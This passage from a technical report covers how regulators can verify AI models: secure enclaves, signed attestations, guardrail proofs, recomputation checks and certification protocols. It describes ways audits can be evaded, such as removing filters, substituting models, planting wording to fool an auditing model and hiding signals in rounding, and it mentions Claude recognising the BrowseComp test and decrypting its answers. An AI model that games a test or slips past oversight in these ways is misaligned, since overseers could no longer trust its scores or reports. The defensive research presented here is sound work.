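5. The company and the institute each check the signature and compare the measurement with their own hash. If everything matches, the company encrypts its weights for the enclave and sends them, and the institute does the same with its questions.
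6. The program runs the test and releases the score. The chip signs a new report that links the score to hashes of the weights and the questions.

Nothing secret reaches the machine before step 5, so neither side loses anything if the wrong program is running. Each side should also send a random number for the chip to include in its report. Otherwise a dishonest operator could replay an old report from when the machine was running the right program.

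The institute would keep the hash of the weights from step 6. Three months later, the company would run its public service in an enclave too, and the regulator would check that the service's reports contain the same hash.

### What the signed report proves

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out the logic in a short formula. A public program *f* takes an input *x* that the verifier knows and a secret input *s*, and produces a result *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*). The chip signs two values:

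*m* = hash of *f*, and *d* = H(*x*, *r*)

The verifier has *f*, *x* and *r*, so it can compute both values itself. If they match and the signature is valid, *f* produced *r* from *x*.

The report establishes only what *f* checks about *s*. If the test program didn't hash the weights and include the hash in its result, the company could load any model and still get a valid report.

A matching measurement also doesn't mean the program is any good. Someone has to read its source code and confirm that it compiles to the exact file the chip measured. Gloria Z notes that many programs don't compile to an identical file each time, which makes the match harder to confirm.

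The operator can also change any setting that the measurement doesn't cover, such as a switch that turns off a safety filter, and the report will look the same. The security firm Trail of Bits put heavy emphasis on gaps of this kind when it audited WhatsApp's design. The measurement describes the enclave only at start-up, so an attacker who exploits a flaw later may be able to change what runs without changing the report. The report also covers only one enclave. The same machine could be running another model in a second enclave, and neither enclave would have any information about the other.

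### Attestable Audits

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a working version of such a test and measured its cost. In their design, the program that manages the enclave is public, but the auditor can keep both its test code and its questions secret from the company. The enclave therefore runs the test code in a sandbox, a restricted area where malicious code can't tamper with the measurements, and releases one combined result. A public log stores the report.

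After the test, when a member of the public uses the model, a new enclave downloads the test report from the log and starts only if the model's hash matches the one in the report. It then returns each reply with a second report that links the model, its test result, the prompt and the reply. A user who receives a harmful reply could take this second report to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

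Schnabl and colleagues ran the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 in one of Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, compressing each weight to four bits so that the model would fit. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summarization), and ToxicChat (which includes attempts to provoke toxic replies).

| | Enclave | Same processor type, no enclave | Graphics chip, uncompressed model |
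|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine, part of which has to stay outside the enclave. Most of the expense came from working without a graphics chip, which Nitro Enclaves couldn't use. Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on a graphics chip. The paper's overhead figure of 21.7 times is for an ordinary processor without the enclave.

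The 2025 prototype ran at 1.84 tokens a second. At that speed, a test of ten thousand answers would take 64 days and cost about $590. FlashProve could prove the same test in 26 hours, for a model fifty times the size. The prototype was therefore slower than a zero-knowledge proof is today, although secure hardware is usually faster.

Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves that include graphics chips to bring the overhead down to about five times, but it has turned out to be much lower. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports a test on Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion weights. Turning on the protection reduced throughput by between 1% and 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. The main processor and the graphics chips each supply signed evidence, which is normally checked once, at start-up, so the check doesn't delay individual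 replies.

Compression also weakened the evidence. An enclave can compress a model and sign a report that links the original's hash to the copy's. The report proves that the copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. A company with enough protected memory could avoid this problem by testing the full model.

### Joining several steps into one chain

Schnabl and colleagues' three stages form a chain of evidence. If *w* is the original model and *w′* the compressed copy, the enclaves sign reports on these pairs:

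- compression: H(*w*) and H(*w′*)
- test: H(*w′*) and the score
- public service: H(*w′*) and a reply

An auditor can follow the hashes from the reply back to the original weights, but the designers wrote this protocol for one kind of audit. If a government wanted to add a second evaluator with classified questions, or have the company fine-tune the model between tests, engineers would have to work out again which reports each party must check before releasing its secrets. They could also make a mistake each time they design a new protocol.

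*Cove*, a framework from 2026, addresses this problem with reusable building blocks. Engineers can combine attested computations into a workflow with several stages and parties, without designing a new chain of trust for each audit. The framework covers three uses: replies from a model with attested capabilities, confidential benchmarks, and checks in which two parties verify each other's capabilities. Its open-source code runs on Intel's enclave technology, TDX, through a commercial cloud service. The demonstration covers only the confidential benchmark from start to finish, so only the design supports the other two uses so far.

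Cocos AI is a platform on which the parties to a joint computation write a manifest of its datasets and programs. The attestation can include this manifest, but *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) criticizes the platform because even a complete manifest doesn't restrict how data moves inside the enclave. A program from the company could be on the approved list and still read the institute's questions. The paper proposes explicit rules for how programs may interact and what data may leave. A government that shares classified test material would need rules like these, since the company's own code runs alongside that material.

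### Proof that a safety filter ran

A company that has committed to a model's weights can still remove the filter around the model. Jin and colleagues' "proof-of-guardrail" partly addresses this problem. The developer puts a public filter program in an enclave and then loads its private AI agent, a system that can use tools as well as answer questions. All the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the filter. For each reply, the chip signs a report that the user can check, and the agent's instructions stay secret.

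Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and two filters: Llama Guard 3, which classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks factual claims against web searches. Running in the enclave made the filters and the agent 25% to 38% slower. With Loki, generating and fact-checking a reply took an average of 22.8 seconds in the enclave, compared with 17.9 seconds outside it. Producing the signed report added about 0.1 seconds, and verifying it took 0.005 seconds. Verification correctly failed whenever the researchers altered the filter's code, the reply or the report.

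Running the agent inside the enclave required a machine that cost 19 cents an hour, while a machine that cost one cent an hour could run it without the enclave. The enclave machine cost about 18 times as much, but 19 cents an hour is too little to matter to a company that serves the public.

A more serious weakness is that the proof does not establish safety, and Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should interpret or advertise it as if it did. In their tests, Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and the proof is equally valid when the filter misses something. Because the filter has to be public, a malicious developer can also test replies against it until some harmful ones get through. The agent might also tamper with the filter if the program lets it run commands inside the enclave.

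The experiment also kept the language models outside the enclave. Both the agent and Llama Guard called models through commercial APIs, so the report proves only that the enclave's code sent each message to the declared service, not which model the service used. A regulator should test how much harmful content a filter catches before making it a condition of approval, and should require the filter's model to run inside the enclave too.

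### A language model as the auditor

A short program can mark multiple-choice answers, but answering many questions about a company requires reading its records. A regulator might ask whether staff used personal data in a training run, and the answer could be spread over thousands of internal documents that the company won't hand over. An "auditor in a box", a 2026 design with a working prototype, puts a language model in an enclave to read such documents.

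The two sides first sign a plan that fixes the records to read, the model, its prompts and the form of the answer. They send their encrypted data to the enclave. The model reads it, and a few lines of ordinary code then release only what the plan allows, such as a yes or a no. This limits the damage if the model misbehaves. One yes-or-no answer a week releases at most 52 bits a year, and at that rate it would take about 30 billion years to leak the weights of FlashProve's test model. A single bit can still be valuable if it reveals to a rival whether the company has started training its next model.

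The same approach could help when customers don't want a developer to read their conversations. The developer would store the conversations encrypted with a key that only the enclave holds, and search them inside the enclave for, say, attempts to make biological weapons. Customers could confirm that the search prompt doesn't also cover their political views. This protects privacy less than keeping no records, because the encrypted conversations still exist and could leak if the security failed.

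Both sides need to trust the model, so the design uses one that anyone can download. However, this lets the company run its own copy and look for wording that, when planted in the records, makes the model answer "no". A government could prevent this by keeping the auditing model secret, but the company would then worry that the model's answers were leaking information. For example, the model might raise a false alarm whenever it found a certain training technique in the records. Using five models from different auditors and taking a majority vote would reduce this risk, because three of the models would have to give the same false answer.

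The auditing model will also make mistakes, so the design lets a wrongly flagged company submit further evidence to the enclave under rules that both sides have signed. A public log records every appeal, so if a company keeps rewording its evidence until it passes, the log will show the rejected attempts.

An evaluation inside an enclave doesn't help if the company feeds the enclave false or incomplete records. The proposed remedy is for a human auditor with wide access to set up the connection to the company's real systems and return regularly to check that it is still in place. This division of labour looks right, because the enclave can repeat a narrow check every week without exposing the records, but someone has to establish that they are the right records. Until there is good evidence on how often the models that run these checks can be fooled, a regulator should treat their answers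 as reasons to investigate, not as findings.

### Trust in the chip maker and the building

An enclave lets a verifier rely less on the developer, but the verifier must then trust the company that made the chip. Someone who obtained the manufacturer's signing keys, or got a false key certified, could produce valid reports for programs that never ran, even without the chip. The main suppliers, Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, are all American. A British institute may accept that for a test of an American model, but a Chinese regulator probably wouldn't.

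If the institute ran its test on enclaves from both Intel and AMD, a forger would have to defeat both to produce a consistent false result. But the weights and questions would then be in two places, and a flaw in either product could expose them. Because of this trade-off, which Schnabl and colleagues point out, the best arrangement depends on whether the parties fear a false result more than a leak.

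Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with enclaves is that hardware is hard to inspect. Open designs for security chips exist, and products such as Chromebooks use some of them, but outsiders still can't see much of how factories make the chips.

Physical security is the more urgent concern. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine could break the leading enclaves from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reported that the findings also undermined the attestation of NVIDIA's graphics chips, which relies on the main processor's enclave.

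The manufacturers didn't dispute the results. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that its products aren't meant to withstand physical attacks of this type. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no fixes. However, AMD did release updates for a separate problem that also requires physical access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though it considered that attack out of scope.

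Some guidance is out of date. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". Governments shouldn't base their plans on that claim.

The company and the institute can choose where to put the machine that runs a test. In the company's data centre, the company could read the institute's questions or falsify the report, while in the institute's building, the institute could copy the model's weights. The best compromise seems to be a guarded site that both sides can inspect, with cameras and an enclosure around the machine that records any attempt to open it.

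The public service is harder to protect, because it runs on thousands of machines that the company or its cloud provider controls. To fake its reports, a company would have to organise a physical attack on its own hardware and keep the staff involved quiet. Heavy penalties and surprise inspections might deter most companies, but they would do much less to deter a state. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that reports from chips in a hostile state's data centre are probably insufficient on their own.

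Regulators also have to keep up with security updates. An attestation includes the version of the chip's internal software, so once a manufacturer fixes a flaw, the regulator can reject reports from machines that haven't installed the fix. Someone has to keep the list of acceptable versions current, because a report may stop being convincing within a month.

### Models that fill several terabytes

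A model with two trillion weights takes up four terabytes at two bytes per weight, plus memory for the text it is processing. According to Supermicro's *Secure AI*, a server with eight of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips has 288 gigabytes of memory per chip, or about 2.3 terabytes in total. Eight is also the most chips that this generation can combine in one protected system. NVIDIA measured low overhead in its speed test, but the weights took up only about 0.4 terabytes, so the result doesn't show that the largest models would run equally well.

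At the AViD workshop in May 2026, the organisers still considered enclaves impractical for large-scale work with models of several terabytes, partly because the chips have to exchange data constantly. If a model is spread over 72 chips, the verifier has to check a report from each one and confirm that every link between them is encrypted, because a single unprotected chip could expose the weights that pass through it.

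NVIDIA's next generation of hardware should remove this limit for many models. NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 in January 2026, and VentureBeat describes it as the first system to extend this protection across a whole rack. It joins 72 graphics chips and 36 ordinary processors in one protected system. AgentWiki puts its graphics memory at 20.7 terabytes, enough to hold the weights of the two-trillion-weight model five times over. NVIDIA says manufacturers have begun shipping systems based on Vera Rubin.

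Larger services will need several racks. At CC Summit (2026) in June, NVIDIA presented ways to attest dozens of chips and switches as a single system and to protect work across more than one machine. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that on 21 October NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers run their most advanced models on dedicated servers owned by other companies.

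These products mainly protect a developer from its cloud provider. With Confidential Bare Metal, as NVIDIA describes it, the AI company operates and verifies the environment itself. A regulator needs protection from the AI company as well, so it would have to insist on a measured program that the company can't change without being detected. The hardware makes this possible, but someone still has to write that program and get both sides to approve it.

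### Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs compared

| | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chip time | About 1–8% | 72–94 times ordinary inference |
| Longest request in published tests | 9,216 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Secrets it can protect | Weights and test questions | Weights |
| What the verifier must trust | The chip maker, its keys, the building's security and the measured code | Cryptographic assumptions and the program that checks the proof |
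| Safe to run on the developer's own machines? | Only with physical safeguards | Yes |

A government has little choice but to use an enclave for a test with secret questions, and a guarded site makes the remaining risk tolerable for most purposes. The choice is less obvious when verifying that the public service still runs the approved model. Enclaves add little enough computation to cover every reply, but they rely on machines the company controls. Zero-knowledge proofs require too much computation for more than a small sample.

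A regulator could combine enclave reports with zero-knowledge proofs. The company would attach an enclave report to every reply, and the regulator would demand proofs for a few hundred short replies chosen at random. To make the two kinds of evidence comparable, an enclave would compute both the plain hash and the cryptographic commitment from the same file of weights. A company that could forge enclave reports would still have to produce valid proofs for any sampled replies that came from the wrong model.

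## Checking outputs by running the model again

Zero-knowledge proofs take far more computation than ordinary inference, and enclaves depend on the chip maker. A simpler method is often enough. The regulator picks some of a model's past replies and runs the model again to see whether it gives the same ones. In the opening case, this recomputation would take four steps.

1. The company logs every request and reply, along with the settings it used. It regularly sends the regulator a commitment to the log, so that it can't rewrite the log later.
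2. The regulator then picks records at random.
3. The company releases those records to equipment that both sides accept. The equipment loads the weights that the company committed to on the day of the test and runs the requests again.
4. The equipment compares the results with the log and reports only whether they match.

Auditors can also check a training run by replaying segments of it. A model's replies are easier to check than training segments because each reply can be rerun without the others.

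### How many replies to check

Suppose a share *p* of the logged replies came from another model. One random check misses the substitution with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* checks catch at least one false record with probability

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 1% and *k* is 300, as in the FlashProve example, the chance of missing every falsified reply is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, which gives the 95% chance of catching the company. The size of the log hardly matters, so 300 checks work as well for a billion replies as for a million. But if the company falsifies only 0.1% of replies, the same chance of catching it takes about 3,000 checks, and a company that falsifies a single reply in a million will almost certainly go undetected. Sampling therefore suits claims about a service as a whole better than claims about one particular reply.

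Checking outputs this way takes a modest amount of computation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) considers checking 3,200 replies a day, with 6,000 tokens in each request and reply, from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. That would keep about three ordinary server processors busy, or at least 30 if they also had to imitate a graphics chip's rounding.

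The 3,200 replies in this estimate come from 50 batches, each a group of 64 requests that a server processes together. If the company cheated on whole batches, the regulator would have only 50 independent checks, and its chance of detecting cheating on 0.1% of batches would fall from 96% to 5%. The regulator would do better to take one reply from each of 3,200 batches.

All of this assumes that an honest company's replies match when someone reruns them, and often they don't.

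### Why honest runs disagree

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that sent the same request 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. The model gave 80 different replies, even though the software always chose the most probable token.

Running a model again can give a different output partly because floating-point rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers. That order varies with the type of chip, the software version and how the work is divided among chips. It also varies with the number of requests processed together, because the software uses different routines for different batch sizes. A user's reply can therefore depend on how busy the service was.

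*Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured these effects in embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. Repeated runs gave identical results. Changing the batch size altered 32-bit results by about one ten-millionth, and 16-bit results on a graphics chip by about one ten-thousandth. With one type of 8-bit compression, a result could shift by 0.03 depending on which other texts were in the batch.

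Such differences are usually harmless. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few component networks called experts, are even harder to rerun exactly. An expert may be able to process only a limited number of tokens at once, so other people's requests can affect which experts process a token. Most services also choose tokens partly at random. Unless the second run uses the same random seed (the number that determines the software's random choices), it will probably give a different reply even if all the arithmetic is identical.

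A verifier can deal with this either by recording enough to reproduce every bit, or by deciding how much difference to tolerate.

### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that most of the apparent randomness in the arithmetic isn't random. On NVIDIA chips with unmodified software, the second run matched the first in every bit when it used the same type of chip, weights, software versions, batch size and division of work among chips. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

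The exception was an operation in which parts of a chip add to a running total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found it only in certain routines for compressed weights. For one Qwen model, using a different routine removed the problem.

The regulator doesn't need the same chips as the company. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA chips, the A100, L40, L40S and H100. All 71 million intermediate values matched in a test of the attention part of a four-billion-weight Qwen model on a 4,000-token text. The company could store only a hash of the final values, since a change anywhere earlier in the computation would almost certainly alter them.

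Exact matching also makes rounding differences useful as evidence. If a company reported a batch of eight requests but had secretly added a ninth, the change in rounding could expose the extra request. This doesn't always work. Neighbouring batch sizes sometimes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

The imitation program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the strongest models. But Cankaya got identical results from repeated runs of several such models on real chips, and the models' code contains no new type of arithmetic, so extending the program to cover them looks feasible. Training is harder because it uses more of the operations whose order varies.

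Developers can instead change their software so that batch size never affects the result. An early version by Thinking Machines Lab slowed the model by about 20%, but DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its V4 models. With this change, however, verifiers can no longer use the outputs to detect a hidden request.

In *EigenAI*, Ribeiro Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) built a platform that relies on reproducing outputs exactly. The operator uses one fixed type of chip and publishes an encrypted log. During a set period, any observer can demand a rerun inside an enclave. If the rerun's output differs from the original by even one byte, the mismatch counts as fraud.

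### Tolerating small differences

A verifier that can't reproduce the developer's exact setup needs a test that allows for rounding differences but still detects a different model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) relies on the observation that rounding disturbs large numbers less than small ones. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, compressed into 258 bytes. The verifier runs the model over the finished text and compares its values with the recorded ones.

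The fingerprints take up about 8 bytes per token. A service that generated a trillion tokens a day would store 8 terabytes of fingerprints a day, whereas the complete last-layer activations of even an eight-billion-weight model would take up 8 petabytes.

TOPLOC rejects a reply if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in scale, or if their digits differ too much. Across different chips and software, honest runs never had more than 28 such mismatches, while a short hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67. In tests on four models with 8 to 70 billion weights, Ong and colleagues had no false alarms and missed no substitutions. They warn that light compression and slight fine-tuning are harder to detect.

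The method is already in use. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained partly on text generated by strangers' computers. TOPLOC checked this text up to 100 times faster than the computers generated it, because a model can process a finished text all at once. The computers' owners earned rewards for valid work and faced penalties for invalid work, and they didn't know which batches would be checked.

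TOPLOC has a gap that matters for regulation. A company could write a reply with a cheap model, run the approved model over the finished text, and submit the resulting fingerprint. The check would pass even though the approved model did not write the reply. Running the approved model as well would use up much of the money saved by cheating, but a company that wanted to hide a change in behaviour might do it anyway.

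Karvonen and colleagues close the gap by checking the choice of tokens. In the sampling method they studied, the software gives every possible token *i* a total

*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

where *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's score for the token, *T* is a setting called temperature and *g*ᵢ is random noise fixed by the seed. The token with the highest total wins. A verifier with the same seed can compute the same totals. If its own winner is "doctor" at 9.31 and the provider's reply says "physician", which scored 9.30, rounding is a good explanation. A gap of 3 would need a different one. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens.

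This test, Token-DiFR, adds nothing to what the provider sends. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. For a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, a copy compressed to 4 bits had a higher average gap over 300 tokens than an honest run more than 99.9% of the time. With false alarms limited to 1%, detection was essentially perfect at 1,000 tokens. Detecting compression of only the model's memory of earlier tokens to 8 bits was harder and could take up to 10,000 tokens. When the honest runs came from a mixture of chips, the test couldn't reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, but matching the provider's hardware and software solved this.

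A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values, as TOPLOC does. It detects 4-bit compression from two tokens. The table shows how much storage each method needed to detect the 8-bit memory compression with near-perfect accuracy.

| Model | Provider's and verifier's chips | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Same | 0.31 bytes per token | 0.63 bytes per token |
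| Qwen3, 30 billion weights | Same | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion weights | Different | 7.25 | 32 |

Karvonen and colleagues also tried Token-DiFR on five public services that offered the small Llama model. Two behaved much as advertised. The other three differed more from the reference, but two of those used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the gap. A failed check shows that something differs from the specification, but finding the cause requires further investigation.

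### Checking one path through the network

Checking a reply by rerunning the model still means repeating the whole computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which the verifier repeats only a tiny part of that computation. The company commits to its weights in advance, and to every intermediate value when it produces a reply.

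1. The verifier picks one of the final values at random.
2. The company reveals that value, the values in the previous layer that feed into it, and the weights that connect them.
3. The verifier recomputes the value and checks that it matches. It then picks one of the earlier values at random and repeats the check, until it reaches the input.

Checking values along a path through the model works better than checking isolated values, because two models often differ very little in their early layers. The path also links the output to the input.

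For the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2, committing to the intermediate values took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a full cryptographic proof on the same machine. Checking took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM, but the proof was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes versus 183 kilobytes. FlashProve has since narrowed the gap in proving time, but it still takes seconds per request.

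In exchange for this speed, the verifier gives up full soundness and relies on trace separation, the statistical assumption that two models whose outputs differ substantially also differ substantially in their intermediate values. The random path must also be likely to pass through values that differ. If both conditions hold, the protocol catches a company that runs the wrong model and submits that model's real values.

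The evidence for the assumption is experimental and includes a comparison of Llama 2 with its chat version on 25 texts. The researchers also tried to forge intermediate values that would fit the committed weights, and failed on all of about 3.5 million paths. But a better forgery method might succeed. If someone changes a single value in a layer of *N* values, a random path misses it with probability at least 1 − 1/*N*. In a layer of 4,096 values, the verifier would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of finding the change. Anchuri and colleagues leave full soundness for language models as an open problem.

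The protocol isn't zero-knowledge either, because every check reveals some of the weights. Several thousand proofs would contain as much data as the entire Llama model. For now, the protocol suits cases where the weights are public or the company trusts the verifier with them.

### Tests that need only an account

Some tests require no cooperation from the company. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that compares two samples of replies, one from the service and one from a trusted copy of the model. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to both, then counts the positions at which two replies have the same character. If replies from the same source match significantly more than replies from different sources, the two sources are probably running different models.

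One version of the test compared tokens, using 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, or 250 replies from each source. It caught a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, while allowing false alarms in 5% of cases. The alterations included compression and watermarking. The test could nearly always tell unrelated models apart, even when it compared characters, but it distinguished closely related Llama models only about three-quarters of the time.

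In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, for less than a dollar per test. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had published, some by as much as an entirely different model would have. The test couldn't establish why, and a difference doesn't necessarily make a service worse.

Old replies from the same service can replace the trusted copy. The institute in the opening case could save a few hundred replies on the day of its test, and the regulator could compare them with new ones three months later. Neither would need to see the weights.

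Later work has extended these tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each token from the service among the tokens a reference model would have chosen, although Karvonen and colleagues note that the test can't reliably detect 8-bit compression. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers. One reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" both gave replies that differed statistically from OpenAI's. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by the limits of their knowledge, and detected all 155 substitutions in tests across 16 services. It raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons, but with so few comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 17%.

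Query tests are much less likely to catch a company that cheats rarely. Cai and colleagues list random substitution as one way to evade them. If a company switches models on 1% of requests, only two or three of 250 replies will come from the wrong model, which barely changes the overall pattern. Recomputing any one of those replies can reveal the switch. Query tests are therefore best used as a cheap way to decide which companies to examine more closely.

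### Who holds the weights

TOPLOC and DiFR both require the verifier to run the model, so an outsider can use them only on models with public weights. For a secret model, someone has to bring the weights together with the records the verifier chooses, in a place that neither side controls alone.

The guarded site described for enclave tests would also work for rerunning the model. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) mentions AFTUNE, a system that reruns sampled blocks of a private model's computation inside an enclave. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that the company keep all the readable records and the verifier hold only commitments to them. When challenged, the company enters the chosen records into a secure environment, which releases an answer in a format agreed beforehand. The design relies on repeating computations and cross-checking the results,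 so that neither side has to trust the other's processors.

The company could also prove the result cryptographically, without giving anyone else the weights. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor poses as an ordinary user, then identifies itself as soon as it has the replies and demands proofs. The company must already have logged the model's scores at each choice of token. This takes about one kilobyte per token even for the largest open models, over a hundred times as much as TOPLOC stores.

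### Complete and honest logs

Recomputation can only test what is in the log. A company could serve some customers with another model, leave those requests out of the log, and pass every check on the rest. Researchers at *AViD Workshop 2026* were still discussing how to log inputs and outputs securely and completely.

A regulator can test for missing records by sending requests through ordinary accounts and looking for each one in the log. By the same arithmetic as before, 300 test requests would very probably expose a company that omits 1% of requests at random. The regulator can also compare each logged reply with the one it received, which catches a company that answers with one model and then reruns the request on the approved model to produce the log entry. Neither check covers requests from the company's own staff or from customers it treats differently.

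Closing that gap requires a record that the company doesn't produce. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a proposal to tap every wire that carries data into or out of a data centre. A device whose design both sides know would remove hidden signals from the traffic, hash it and send the hashes to the verifier. The verifier couldn't read the data, but it could later ask the company to send chosen inputs again and confirm that the hashes match. If a computation's results never left the building, there would still be no outgoing traffic to check.

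Tolerance for rounding leaves another way to leak data. If one token in fifty could take either of two values without arousing suspicion, a service that generated a billion tokens a day could hide 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes, in each day's replies. That is far too little to smuggle out a large model's weights quickly, but enough for many messages. A domestic regulator can probably accept this, while rival states checking each other would have more reason to insist on exact reproduction.

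Logs also contain customers' conversations. Hashes let the company withhold the text of a record until the regulator selects it, but the company has to store the text until then. A company that has promised some customers "zero data retention" can't store their text that long, so the regulator would have to select and rerun those requests before the company deletes them.

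## Why a valid proof can support a false claim

Suppose the company in the opening case passes every check described so far. Its proofs are valid, its log is complete, and it serves the model that the institute tested. The regulator now knows that a certain model gave certain answers to certain questions. But it wanted to know whether the model is accurate, fair or safe for the public, and it can conclude that it is only if four more things are true.

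1. The company committed to everything that affects the public's replies.
2. The test measures what the regulator cares about.
3. The test data is fresh, so that neither the developer nor the model could prepare for it.
4. The model behaves in use as it behaved under test.

Any of these can fail while the proof remains valid. Removing a safety filter breaks the first, for example, and choosing the wrong test can do as much damage. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that uses a model to decide claims and saves money whenever the model denies one. If 2% of claims involve rare diseases, a model that wrongly denies all of these and gets the rest right will be 98% accurate. A regulator that asked for 95% accuracy would get a true certificate for a model it would not have approved. Similarly, a formal proof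 can show that a system meets a specification that requires too little.

### A certificate for 99% and a score of 30%

Stale test data is a weakness in many published designs. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine schemes for certifying a model without revealing it and found that six were at least partly vulnerable. Three were vulnerable as described. The other three didn't specify when the developer sees the test data, but their designers suggested using public datasets, which would make them vulnerable too.

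In one experiment, a model certified as more than 99% accurate could score below 30% on fresh data from the same source. In another, a model that looked almost perfectly fair to men and women in the audit treated them about as differently as possible afterwards. Neither result required breaking the cryptography. The certificates were accurate about the audit data, and standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data didn't reveal the problem.

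Most of these experiments used decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple comparisons. The evidence for neural networks is preliminary, and the 30% figure doesn't predict how far a language model's score would fall. But language models can memorise test answers, so a regulator has little reason to think they avoid the problem.

The data can also become less reliable over time, even if the developer is honest. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Its answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model taking the test may find them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A proof of such a run would correctly show that the committed model had produced the right answers, but those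 answers would be weak evidence of how well it searches.

### Commit first, then draw the test

The repair is mainly a matter of order. Luck and colleagues call their protocol "commit-sample-prove".

1. The developer commits to its model and sends the commitment to the regulator.
2. The regulator draws test questions at random from a source that the developer doesn't control.
3. The developer receives the questions, runs the model and returns a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model reached the pass mark.
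4. The regulator checks the proof against the commitment and the questions.

The commitment is binding, so the developer can't adapt the model to questions it sees afterward. In the opening case, the company must therefore publish *c* before the institute shows it any questions.

The repair doesn't require a new proof system. The three schemes with unclear timing could supply the proof in step 3. One of the nine schemes already had the right order. In Kang and colleagues' protocol, the developer commits to the model before the client reveals the test set, and both sides deposit money that they lose if they back out.

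With the model fixed first, an old result in statistics gives the number of questions needed. Let *p* be the share of all possible questions from the source that the model would answer correctly, and *p̂* its score on *n* questions drawn at random. Hoeffding's bound limits the chance that the test overstates the true score by *δ* or more:

P(*p̂* − *p* ≥ *δ*) ≤ e^(−2*nδ*²)

To hold the overstatement to two percentage points with 99% confidence, the regulator sets *δ* to 0.02 and the right-hand side to 0.01:

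*n* = ln(100) / (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 4.605 / 0.0008 ≈ 5,760

Narrowing the margin to one point would take four times as many questions, about 23,000. Raising the confidence to 99.9% at the original margin would take only about 8,600. None of these numbers depends on the size of the model. One chip running FlashProve could prove 5,760 answers in less than a day, so finding that many good new questions may well be harder than proving the answers.

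A pass mark also has to be fair to an honest developer, whose model might score slightly below its true accuracy by chance. Luck and colleagues allow for errors in both directions. Suppose the regulator requires 95% accuracy and sets *δ* to 0.02, so that it passes any model that scores at least 93%. With 10,000 questions, a model that is truly 95% accurate fails less than once in a thousand tests, and a model that is less than 91% accurate passes less than once in a thousand. The regulator can therefore certify 91% accuracy. To guarantee 95%, it has to set the pass mark at 97%.

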